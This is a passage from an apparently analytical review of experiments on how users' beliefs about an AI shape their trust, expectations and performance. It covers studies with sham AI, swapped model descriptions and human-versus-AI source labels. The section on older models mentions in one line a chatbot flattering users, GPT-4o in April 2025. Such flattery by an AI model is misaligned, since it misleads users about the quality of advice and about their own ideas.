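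The warning may have reduced persuasion itself by more than 48%. The chatbot mostly argued against people's starting position, so some of the 8.4 points is probably regression to the mean, which a warning could not prevent. However, demand effects may have inflated the 48%, since people warned about manipulation may infer that the researchers want them to resist it.

General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 after these warnings, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). This fits Liu's explanation fairly well, since people seem to have examined the arguments more sceptically without concluding that AI was malicious. A warning could therefore affect what people do with a chatbot's replies even if their answers to a question about its motives barely change. *AI Watchdog* similarly reports that advance warnings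 did not measurably increase how much manipulation people said they had noticed, although that experiment had only about 150 participants across five conditions.

### The feedback loop

In the 2023 experiment, people who were told that the chatbot was caring also wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive. Telling people it was manipulative had the opposite effect. Pattie Maes, the senior researcher, told MIT News that the difference grew as the conversation went on.

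The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. A user who expects care might begin by thanking the chatbot and describing a hard week, while one who expects a sales trick might begin by asking why it wants to know. GPT-3 produces a likely continuation of the text so far, and a kind reply is more likely to follow a friendly message than a hostile one. The first user takes the kind reply as proof of care and confides a little more, so the model's next reply continues a warmer transcript. The suspicious user gets a cooler answer, takes it as confirmation and becomes curter.

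A simple equation shows why such a loop would make the two groups drift apart, and why the drift should eventually stop. Let *g*<sub>t</sub> be the difference in tone between the two groups' messages at turn *t*. Belief alone contributes a constant difference *b*. The chatbot reproduces a fraction *k* of the user's tone in its reply, and the user carries a fraction *c* of the reply's tone into the next message. Then

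*g*<sub>t+1</sub> = *b* + *c* · *k* · *g*<sub>t</sub>

which starts at *b* and, if *c* · *k* is below 1, settles at *b* / (1 − *c* · *k*). The table uses invented values, with *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that mirrors tone (*k* = 0.75) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot that ignores tone (*k* = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

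ELIZA is close to the case in the second row. It looks for keywords and fills in templates, so its answers hardly change with the user's tone. A person who mentions their mother, fondly or bitterly, may get the same invitation to talk about the family. The user's expectations can still affect what they write and how they read the answer. Scientific American reports that the expectation effect appeared with GPT-3 and was absent with ELIZA. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the effects were stronger for the more sophisticated system.

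With about 52 people per combination of chatbot and description, a comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.55 or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect with ELIZA. The chatbots may also differ because ELIZA's limitations become obvious within a few exchanges, so the description should influence users less. That would make the effect smaller with ELIZA even if mirroring played no part.

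Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by using a capable language model and preventing it from mirroring. If the gap between the groups then stopped growing, mirroring probably caused the growth. The MIT team has proposed a similar chatbot for a different purpose. It would answer very trusting users in a neutral or slightly negative way to keep the conversation balanced.

The evidence is better for some steps of the loop than for others. Random assignment shows that the statement changed the tone of conversations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions of an AI's capability can also change how people write to it. But the 2023 experiment did not randomise the tone of the chatbot's replies, so the claim that warmer replies strengthened users' beliefs rests on the order of events within conversations. Within a group, people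 who started in a better mood could produce some of the same pattern by writing warmly throughout and thinking well of the chatbot at the end.

Expectations can also affect how people interpret a reply. Pat Pataranutaporn gave The Tech the example of a chatbot that writes "I miss you". Users who believe in its empathy will take this as friendship, while those who suspect the company behind it will take it as a trick to keep them hooked.

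Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who saw the disclosures about manipulation. About 40% of the messages contained no pushback, 28% disputed the chatbot's advice, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. Many people who distrusted the chatbot evidently kept talking to it normally. The chatbot was also instructed to back off when a user resisted, so those who did push back would have met less pressure. Part of the protection may therefore have come from a change in the conversation, and not just from more sceptical reading.

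### One conversation with an old model

GPT-3 was already an old model when the experiment was published in October 2023. The size of the loop depends heavily on how a chatbot responds to tone. A chatbot that stays courteous with hostile users has a low *k* for hostility, so suspicion should do less damage than it did with GPT-3. A chatbot that flatters people, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, may have a high *k* for warmth. The 2023 percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect with a 2026 chatbot, although the reasoning behind the loop still applies to any system that adapts to its user.

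Each participant also had only one session. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that the loop reinforces beliefs "over a short time" and call for research over longer periods. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Ed Finn, another of the researchers, said that trust is very hard to regain after a bad start. That may be true, but the study could not test it in a single session.

Longer use could weaken or strengthen the influence of a description. In the Bayesian model of the previous section, the influence fades with each conversation because the user gathers independent evidence. The feedback loop makes that evidence less independent. If a suspicious user's coldness makes every conversation cooler, sixteen conversations will all provide evidence with the same bias, and the user may become more confident of a mistaken belief. However, people bring different moods and tasks to a chatbot on different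 days, so a suspicious user might once ask it a friendly question and be pleasantly surprised.

### Beliefs about an AI's inner nature

Whether a chatbot cares depends partly on whether it can have feelings or intentions at all, and descriptions can influence what people believe about that too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each less than five minutes long, presented language models in one of three ways: as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

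| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a category that also included having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two kinds by about half a point each, but people who watched it still mostly denied that language models have emotions. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating its content. It appeared again nine months later in a new experiment with 604 people.

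However, people who saw the companion video trusted the output of language models less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 vs. 4.77). This seems to conflict with the 2023 result, in which a caring description increased trust. The results may differ because caring implies good intentions, which having a mind does not, and because trusting a language model's output is different from trusting a companion with one's troubles. A company that presents its chatbot as a friend could therefore make people more likely to think it has a mind but less likely to rely on the facts it gives.

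Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate the belief that an AI is autonomous (able to govern itself) from the belief that it is sentient (able to sense and feel). Stories about AI usually combine the two. Three pilot studies with 374 people established what laypeople mean by the words. The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,702 participants in all.

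All participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the first experiment, some read that Corion could turn itself on at will and had once stopped its calculations to read about wind when a cool breeze came in. Others read that it could never turn itself on. In the second experiment, some read that Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure from the breeze, and others read that it was not sentient and felt nothing. Everyone then read about a workday when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime. The table shows the effect of each description as Cohen's *d*, with positive values meaning higher scores.

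| Outcome | Autonomous rather than not (254 people) | Sentient rather than not (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion seems autonomous | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion seems sentient | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion seems to have a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

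The values of about 3 mainly confirm that people had read the description. The values of 1.30 and 1.64 are more interesting because they concern a capacity that the description was not meant to convey. People who read that Corion governed itself inferred that it could feel, and people who read that it could feel inferred that it governed itself. These inferences were much weaker in the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, which described both capacities to everyone, in all four combinations. Autonomy explained only about 2% of the variation in perceived sentience that the sentience description did not explain. People apparently make inferences about an AI's inner nature when they lack information about it, and mostly stop when they are given that information.

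Reading about one imaginary assistant slightly changed opinions about AI in general, as the lower rows of the table show. The moral effects were small but fairly consistent. In the third and fourth experiments, both descriptions again increased agreement that AIs deserve good treatment. Describing the assistant as autonomous also made AI seem more harmful each time, though the effect was barely significant in the largest experiment (*p* = 0.043).

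Describing an AI as sentient did not consistently affect perceived harm or support for bans. It increased perceived harm in the second experiment but had no significant effect on it in the third or fourth. Support for bans rose in the second experiment, fell in the third and did not change in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release, or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience", could have caused the reversal in the third, but removing the labels in the fourth did not restore the original effect. It is safest to assume that the description has no reliable effect on support for bans.

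Pauketat and colleagues calculate an average *d* of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy across all outcomes. Neither average describes a typical outcome, because both combine very large effects on beliefs about Corion with small effects on attitudes to AI. Sentience still had the larger average effect when the researchers left out perceived autonomy and perceived sentience. Participants never talked to Corion, so they could judge it only from the description.

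## Being told that an AI is strong or weak

Users hear far more about an AI's ability than about its motives. Before they type anything, they may have seen a benchmark score, a launch announcement or a name such as "Pro" or "mini". The early experiments on such claims used a sham AI, the equivalent of a sugar pill. Researchers describe the system to participants as AI support, but it does nothing.

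The method grew out of research on video games and social media. Kosch and colleagues describe players who found a game more immersive after being falsely told that it adapted its difficulty to them, and people who felt more in control of a news feed when it had settings to adjust, even though the settings did nothing. Kosch and colleagues wanted to know whether a sham AI could also change how well people thought they had performed and how well they actually performed.

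### Word puzzles, cards and flashed letters

In Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, people recruited online unscrambled 20 English words, with 45 seconds for each. Everyone got the same words in random order, but the researchers described three versions of the task and told each person which one they had. In the first version, nothing adjusted the difficulty. In the second, an algorithm supposedly made the puzzles easier after a run of mistakes and harder after correct answers. In the third, a neural network supposedly used the webcam to judge the player's stress from heart rate and facial expressions, then chose puzzles to suit. The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed 255, mainly because many of the others had misunderstood the instructions.

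People who thought the puzzles responded to their mistakes had higher expectations of their own performance than people who were not told of any adaptation (Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.5). They also rated their performance higher afterwards (roughly 0.35). The webcam story, though more elaborate, had no clear effect on either rating. Both groups were more likely than the group not told of any adaptation to agree that the puzzles had adapted well, although no adaptation had taken place. Error rates did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 100 people tried both the webcam version and the unadjusted one. This time they rated their performance higher with the webcam AI, but their error rates again did not differ significantly.

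Some of the higher expectation in the first experiment was reasonable, because anyone who hears that mistakes make the next puzzle easier has grounds to expect a better score. With 80 or 90 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference in errors of 1.3 puzzles out of 20, but it could easily have missed a difference of half a puzzle. Kosch and colleagues also report that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but ability could explain both, since people who are good at word puzzles presumably know it.

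Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, studied risk-taking rather than skill. They fitted 30 people with electrode caps and told them that an AI would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to improve their thinking. The system played no sounds. Participants then played a card game, once with the system supposedly on and once with it supposedly off. They saw the cards face up for one second before the computer shuffled them too fast to follow. Each winning card added 10 or 30 points, and a losing card subtracted 250 or 750. Players could stop at any time, so the number of cards they turned over measured how much risk they were willing to take.

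In the 27 people analysed, risk-taking rose when the system was supposedly on, but the rise depended on how much they expected the system to help. This makes sense, since turning over more cards is a good strategy for somebody who can keep track of the losing ones. The researchers did not assign these expectations, though, and people who expect a lot from a brain stimulator may also differ from others in other ways.

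Villa and colleagues also report that participants still believed in the improvement after the game, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average agreement that the system had improved performance was 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers tested this against 3 as the neutral value, but the midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant was close to undecided.

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a discouraging description of an AI can worsen people's performance, just as an encouraging one might improve it. The main analysis of this laboratory study included 64 people. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. They did this 200 times while an AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, measured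 by electrodes on two fingers, and 200 times with the AI supposedly switched off. In fact, the pace was random throughout. About half the participants had read that the system was reliable and had improved other people's performance. The rest had read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had made people perform worse and feel more stressed.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI, with no clear difference between them. On average, people estimated that they would get, or had got, about 142 out of 200 answers right with the AI on and 130 with it off. They resisted the claim that this system would hold them back, much as people resisted the claim that a chatbot was manipulative.

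Their actual performance improved much less than they thought. With the AI supposedly on, they answered in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.1% of answers right instead of 89.4%. Practice improved their speed more, by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the session. The order of the conditions varied between participants, so practice does not explain the AI's apparent benefit. Workload ratings and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, did not differ between the conditions.

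### What the drift-diffusion model adds

People can usually answer faster by accepting more mistakes, so a gain in both speed and accuracy needs some explanation. Kloft and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options. In this model, the brain gathers noisy evidence about the letter until the total reaches one of two thresholds, and then the person answers. Three quantities determine the result:

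- the drift rate *v*, which is how fast useful evidence builds up
- the boundary separation *a*, which is how much evidence a person wants before answering
- the non-decision time *τ*, which covers seeing the letter and moving the finger

If a person starts midway between the thresholds and the noise has a standard size, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*av*</sup>). The average response time is *τ* plus the average time it takes the evidence to reach a threshold. The values below are invented. The first set produces performance much like that in the experiment, and the rest change one quantity at a time.

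| | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*v* = 2, *a* = 1.1, *τ* = 390 ms) | 90.0% | 610 ms |
| Evidence builds up faster (*v* = 2.2) | 91.8% | 599 ms |
| Person wants more evidence (*a* = 1.2) | 91.7% | 640 ms |
| Seeing and moving take less time (*τ* = 380 ms) | 90.0% | 600 ms |

Caution alone makes people more accurate but slower. When Kloft and colleagues fitted the model to the responses, they found that people with the sham AI gathered evidence faster, wanted slightly more of it before answering, and spent less time on seeing and moving. Participants seem to have been more alert and a little more careful. Kloft and colleagues suggest that the sham AI made them more confident, which other research has linked to faster evidence gathering (a higher drift rate).

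The effect is less certain than it looks because the statistical models accounted for differences in participants' overall speed, but not for differences in how much the sham AI affected them. This part of the analysis used more than 22,000 responses from only 58 participants, so the models overstated the strength of the evidence about people in general. Kloft and colleagues put the effect on speed at 0.12 standard deviations of the within-participant differences between conditions. In an ordinary paired test with 58 people, an effect would have to be about 0.26 to reach significance. The drift-diffusion analysis has the same weakness.

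Kloft and colleagues argue that demand characteristics cannot explain the gain, because people who had read that the AI would harm their performance still did better with it. This counts against a simple wish to confirm the description, but the screen always displayed whether the AI was on, and participants may have concentrated harder when it was on because that was obviously the important half of the study. When the researchers revealed the deception, 27 people said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 had had some doubts and 10 had not believed in it. The gain did not depend on these answers, which is odd if belief produced it, although people who have just learned of a trick may exaggerate how suspicious they had been.

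The discouraging description might also have failed because people skimmed it. Kloft and colleagues recruited 95 people for an online follow-up and analysed data from 90. They gave everyone the discouraging description, and about half had to answer every question about it correctly before continuing.

| Expected effect of the AI | No need to answer correctly | Had to answer correctly | Neutral value |
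|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall performance (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.59 | 4 |
| Faster work (0 to 100) | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| Extra correct answers | 20 | 3 | 0 |

People who had understood the description expected less from the AI, and their estimate of extra correct answers was no longer clearly above zero. So a negative description can lower the expectations of people who understand it, even if it does not make those expectations negative. Many participants said their optimism came from their general view of AI. One wrote that AI models enhance performance, "so I have no doubt that this one will do the same".

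### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

Some companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" when the only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested how such claims affect users. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, which they described differently in each of three conditions. Each student was told in one condition that the mouse had no AI support, in another that machine learning would smooth and speed up the cursor, and in a third that an AI would also use their heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat, supposedly measured by a sensor under the left hand. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the deception more believable. Each student clicked 675 times, and when interviewed afterwards, none suspected a deception.

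The measure of performance was throughput, which comes from Fitts' law, a description of the trade-off between speed and accuracy in pointing. Throughput is the difficulty of reaching a target divided by the movement time, in bits per second. For a target of width *W* at distance *D*, the difficulty is log<sub>2</sub>(2*D*/*W*) bits, so it rises by one bit when the distance doubles or the width halves. A target 25 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of 5 bits, and a person with a throughput of 5.5 bits per second reaches it in about 0.9 seconds.

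The last column below gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the biosensor description and no AI, calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

| | No AI | Predictive AI | AI with biosensor | Biosensor minus no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | +1.3 to +2.8 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 | −9 to +2 |
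| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 | −18 to −2 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% | −1.2 to +1.1 points |

Expectations rose by about two points out of seven, a very large effect for such a familiar device. Nothing else clearly changed. Usability ratings may have fallen. The interval excludes zero and an analysis of variance gave *p* = 0.02, but the ratings were not normally distributed, and a test that does not assume normality gave *p* = 0.10. If the fall was real, the label may not have caused it, because the biosensor version required people to keep one hand on a sensor, and one participant complained of having to concentrate on that hand.

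von Felten and colleagues chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 28 people who each try every condition, a comparison of two conditions has that chance only if the effect is about 0.55 standard deviations of their individual differences. What this excludes depends on the outcome. Pointing performance hardly varied within a person, so the study makes a gain of more than about 4% in throughput unlikely. The interval for workload is much wider and leaves room for a fall of nine points, which is more than half a standard deviation. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI label does not make people much better at clicking, but weak evidence that it leaves their sense of effort unchanged.

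This result does not contradict Kloft and colleagues either. Their participants were about 1% faster with the sham AI, and throughput in this study was about 1% higher with the biosensor description than with no description. A study would need roughly 550 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.12 standard deviations.

In interviews, participants called the mouse with predictive AI "smoother" and "faster", and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. The standard questionnaires showed no such advantage. Participants may have looked for a difference to report because the interviewer asked about one, or the questionnaires may have been too coarse to detect it.

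### Chatbots with swapped descriptions

Studies with a sham AI can isolate the effect of belief, but most users have a working system. Morabito and colleagues ran the study closest to ordinary chatbot use, varying what people were told about a model separately from which model they got. The study used three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Participants saw a page that named a model, gave its release year, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with others from the same company. They then often received answers from a different model.

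| Model that answered | Page showed the weakest | Page showed the middle one | Page showed the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | accurate | oversold | oversold |
| Middle | undersold | accurate | oversold |
| Strongest | undersold | undersold | accurate |

The researchers assigned 18 people to each combination, 162 in all. Everyone did the same three tasks in the same order. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters. For "CRTW", one good answer was "Cats Request Tuna Weekends". The best entry in each task won $10.

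Before the tasks, participants rated how useful and easy to use the chatbot would be, from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed, from 1 to 7.

| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold | Oversold vs. undersold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | *d* = 0.43 |
| Intelligent | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | *d* = 0.66 |

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. Undersold models scored well below accurately described ones (*d* = −0.53), while oversold models scored only slightly above them (*d* = 0.12, not significant). One sentence in the procedure description places these first questionnaires before the page about the model, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the page, and random assignment alone would produce a gap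 this large only about once in a thousand studies.

### Did the gap survive use?

Morabito and colleagues mainly claim that the gap narrowed with use but did not close. Ratings of undersold models rose, ratings of oversold models fell, and ratings of accurately described models fell slightly. However, neither the main text nor the appendix reports the size of the gap after use or a test of whether it differed from zero. The appendix charts ratings before and after use, but combines all the groups.

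The paper does report that the change in ratings depended on the mismatch. With the actual model held constant, the more a page had undersold it, the more its rating rose. This may look like evidence of a lasting effect, but the same pattern would appear if the effect had vanished. Suppose two people use the same model. One starts by rating its intelligence at 5.5 and the other at 4.8, and after an hour both say 5.1. The first rating has fallen by 0.4 and the second has risen by 0.3, exactly as the reported pattern requires, yet no gap is left. What matters is

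gap after use = gap before use + (change among oversold − change among undersold)

and the pattern shows only that the part in brackets is negative.

The sample was also too small to detect small gaps reliably. With 54 people in each group, a gap is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.38. If the initial gap of 0.43 in usefulness had halved, the remaining gap would not have been significant.

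A simple comparison of ratings after use would also have to account for which model each person used. Two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model and two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. If better models earn better ratings, this brings the two groups' ratings closer together, so a gap that still favoured the oversold group would understate the effect of the description. The design allows for a better analysis that predicts each person's final rating from both the model they used and the model they saw described. This would test the title's claim that users rate the pitch and not the product. The study shows that a description affects first impressions and that use brings them closer together, but it does not establish how much of the gap remains.

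### Prompting and the quality of the work

In the letters task, people with oversold models sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them. People with undersold models wrote longer messages and built more on the chatbot's previous answer. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but the comparison does not adjust for the actual model. Someone with GPT-3.5 may send "try again" several times because the jokes are bad, however the model was described. The difference in prompting may come from the description, the model or disappointment at getting a weaker model than expected.

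The effect was also weak or inconsistent in the other two tasks. Descriptions may matter more when the user's own ideas shape the result, as they did most in the letters task. Their influence may also build up over a session. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, because the letters task always came last.

The researchers also tracked 17 measures of behaviour in each of three tasks. With 51 comparisons, two or three would be significant by chance even if the descriptions had no effect, and they did not correct any *p*-values for the number of tests. They rely instead on results that recur across both rating scales, which is reasonable for first impressions but doesn't address chance findings in the behavioural measures. The initial gap in perceived intelligence (*p* = 0.0009) would easily remain significant after a correction, but the gap in usefulness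 (*p* = 0.029) would narrowly miss significance after correcting for just two tests.

GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5. Quality clearly rose with the actual model, by 0.44 standard deviations per step from weakest to middle or from middle to strongest. It did not differ significantly with the description, for which the estimate was 0.14 standard deviations per step from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold (95% confidence interval about −0.12 to 0.39). The study is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the description, since the full difference between undersold and oversold could be nearly 0.8 standard deviations in favour of overselling or about 0.2 against it.

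The scoring was unreliable too. Three people rated a sample of the work, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was only 0.30. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the raters' combined judgment was also 0.30 overall, with 0.48 for work done with the Claude models and 0.18 (not significant) for work done with the GPT models. Some of this unreliability is unavoidable, since people disagree about what is funny. Random scoring errors would not create a difference between models, but they could hide a modest effect of the description.

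### What changed people's minds

Morabito and colleagues also tried to explain why some people's ratings rose and others' fell. The quality of a person's work predicted almost none of the change, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for ratings of usefulness and 0.11 for ratings of intelligence. Whether the model had met expectations predicted much more (0.47 and 0.50), as did the change in people's confidence that they could do the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). They conclude that people's impressions change because of their experience with the model rather than the output.

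Noisy scoring may partly explain the weak result for quality. Suppose the quality of the work, as people would judge it, truly correlates 0.5 with the change in impression. If the scores correlate only 0.3 with that quality and the rest is random error, they will correlate about 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 with the change in impression, which is borderline significant in a sample of 162.

The questions almost guarantee the strong result for expectations. The outcome is a person's rating after use minus their rating before. The predictor is whether they said, after each task, that the model fell short of, met or exceeded their expectations. Both compare what people got with what they had expected. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two measures use different scales at different times. This rules out a purely arithmetical link, but it doesn't mean they measure different things. Confidence also overlaps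 with the outcome. People agreed or disagreed that they had succeeded at a task "using the chatbot", and then that the chatbot had improved their chances of success.

These results therefore provide little evidence about whether expectations outweigh quality. Morabito and colleagues nevertheless extend their conclusion to public leaderboards. How well it applies there depends largely on whether voters know which model they are judging.

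### Choosing the weaker model

People sometimes choose a model they have been told is weaker, for instance because it uses less energy. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people in Britain a choice between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. For 173 of the participants, chosen at random, the researchers added energy labels like those on European fridges, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one.

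Of the people who saw the stars alone, 4.7% chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who also saw the energy labels. Among the people who saw the labels, those who had picked the three-star model were less happy with it.

| Median | Chose five stars (105 people) | Chose three stars (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Perceived quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Number of prompts | 4.0 | 4.5 |

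The differences in satisfaction and quality were significant after correction for multiple tests, but the differences in the prompts and their length were not. The study had little chance of detecting small differences in either the prompts or their length.

Klesel and Messer call the lower ratings a placebo effect, though they would be a nocebo effect, since people expected something worse. But the researchers assigned only the energy labels at random, and participants chose their own model. People who gave up two stars to save electricity may care less about AI, or disapprove of it, and might have rated any chatbot lower. People who chose the best model may have wanted to feel that they had chosen well. Klesel and Messer tried to reduce such problems by comparing only people who had seen the energy labels, but those people still chose their own model.

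Randomly assigning people to the three-star or five-star model would show whether the description affects satisfaction. Without that, it would be fairer to compare everyone who saw the energy labels with everyone who did not, because those groups were assigned at random. The labels moved about 35% of people to the three-star model. If its description lowers satisfaction by 0.67 points, the difference between the medians, average satisfaction should be about 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.23 points lower among people who saw the labels. This comparison is also flawed, because an F for energy could itself lower satisfaction with the five-star model.

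### What moved in each study

Descriptions changed expectations in nearly all of these experiments, but people did not always respond the same way when told that an AI was weak. Kloft and colleagues' participants stayed optimistic about a system that had supposedly made other people perform worse, while Morabito and colleagues' participants marked down a model described as old and limited. But the two studies asked different questions. Kloft and colleagues asked whether people would do better with the AI than without it, and even a poor assistant may seem better than none. Morabito and colleagues asked how intelligent the model was, on a page that made it easy to compare the model with stronger ones.

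Results after use are less consistent. In the table, "no clear change" means the researchers found no significant difference, though a real one could have gone undetected in the smaller studies. A dash means they did not or could not measure the outcome.

| Study | Expectation before use | Rating after use | Behaviour | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment (255 people) | Higher with one of two AI descriptions | Higher with the same description | — | No clear change |
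| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment (100) | Higher | Higher | — | No clear change |
| Villa and colleagues (27) | Higher | Near the midpoint of the scale | More risk-taking among people who expected the system to help | — |
| Kloft and colleagues, laboratory (64) | Higher with AI, whichever description people read | Own score still judged higher with AI; no clear change in workload | Slightly more cautious answers | About 1% faster and 0.7 points more accurate, on uncertain evidence |
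| Kloft and colleagues, online (90) | Above neutral, but lower when people had to understand the negative description | — | — | — |
| von Felten and colleagues (28) | Much higher | No clear change in workload or usability | — | No clear change |
| Morabito and colleagues (162) | Higher if oversold, lower if undersold | Gap narrowed; remaining size not reported | Different prompting, partly explicable by the actual models | Followed the actual model; no clear change with the description |
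| Klesel and Messer (173) | — | Lower among people who chose the three-star model | No clear change in prompting | — |

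## Being told that a person or a machine wrote the reply

The last two sections covered descriptions of what an AI was like. A source label indicates only whether a person or a machine wrote the text. To isolate the label's effect, researchers show everyone the same text and vary only its stated author, so some participants get a false label. Comparing real human replies with real AI replies would also measure the effects of differences in length, tone and content.

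Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, used this design in two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short online exchanges, each with a medical question and an answer, on topics such as acid reflux or giving up smoking. The stated author of the answers was a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI.

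In the first experiment, people rated the answers as more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28) if they thought a physician had written them than if they thought an AI had. A *d* of 0.27 means that a random reader from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random reader from the AI group about 58% of the time. Answers labeled as the joint work of a physician and an AI were rated no higher than answers labeled as the work of an AI alone. The joint label was the only accurate one, because ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it.

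The label had no effect on how easy people found the answers to understand. This fits the Bayesian model described earlier, in which a description matters most when quality is hard to judge. Readers know whether they have understood an answer, but few can tell whether it is medically sound. The result also suggests that people were not marking down everything about the AI. Demand characteristics are also a less likely explanation than usual, because each participant saw only one label and so had little reason to suspect a comparison.

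The second experiment, with 1,230 people in Britain, found the same pattern and added two measures. People were less willing to follow advice labelled as involving an AI (*d* of at least 0.31). But when offered a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, 19.3% saved it after the "physician" label and 18.5% after the "AI" label. With 410 people in each group, the real gap could be as large as about six percentage points. Saving a link also takes little effort, and curiosity about an AI tool may have offset some distrust of it.

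Participants in those experiments read about other people's problems. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants read replies about their own emotional situations. An AI wrote the replies, which the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them. The effect appeared with different language models, reply lengths and delays.

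The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, which makes it harder to call a bias. "I feel for you" may be true if a person wrote it and is probably false if a language model did, so a reader who counts sincerity as part of empathy has good reason to rate the same words differently.

Rubin and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to replies labeled as human when they suspected that AI had helped write them. But the researchers did not assign these suspicions, and a bland reply could make someone both suspect AI and feel less supported.

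### Crossing the actual source with the stated one

An experiment that uses only AI-written replies cannot show whether people would like human-written replies better, or whether the label would affect those replies as much. To test both, researchers need to collect replies from people and from an AI, then label each kind "human" for some readers and "AI" for others.

Let *T* be the amount by which people rate the AI's text above the human text when both have the same label, and let *L* be the amount that a "human" label adds to any text. If the two effects simply add up, the AI's lead will be

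- *T* if both texts have the same label
- *T* − *L* if both labels are true
- *T* + *L* if both labels are false

A study with true labels could therefore find no difference between people and AI even though readers clearly prefer the AI's text.

In an early crossed experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), *AI can help people feel heard*, participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human-written ones, but they felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, people felt about equally heard by AI and humans, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025).

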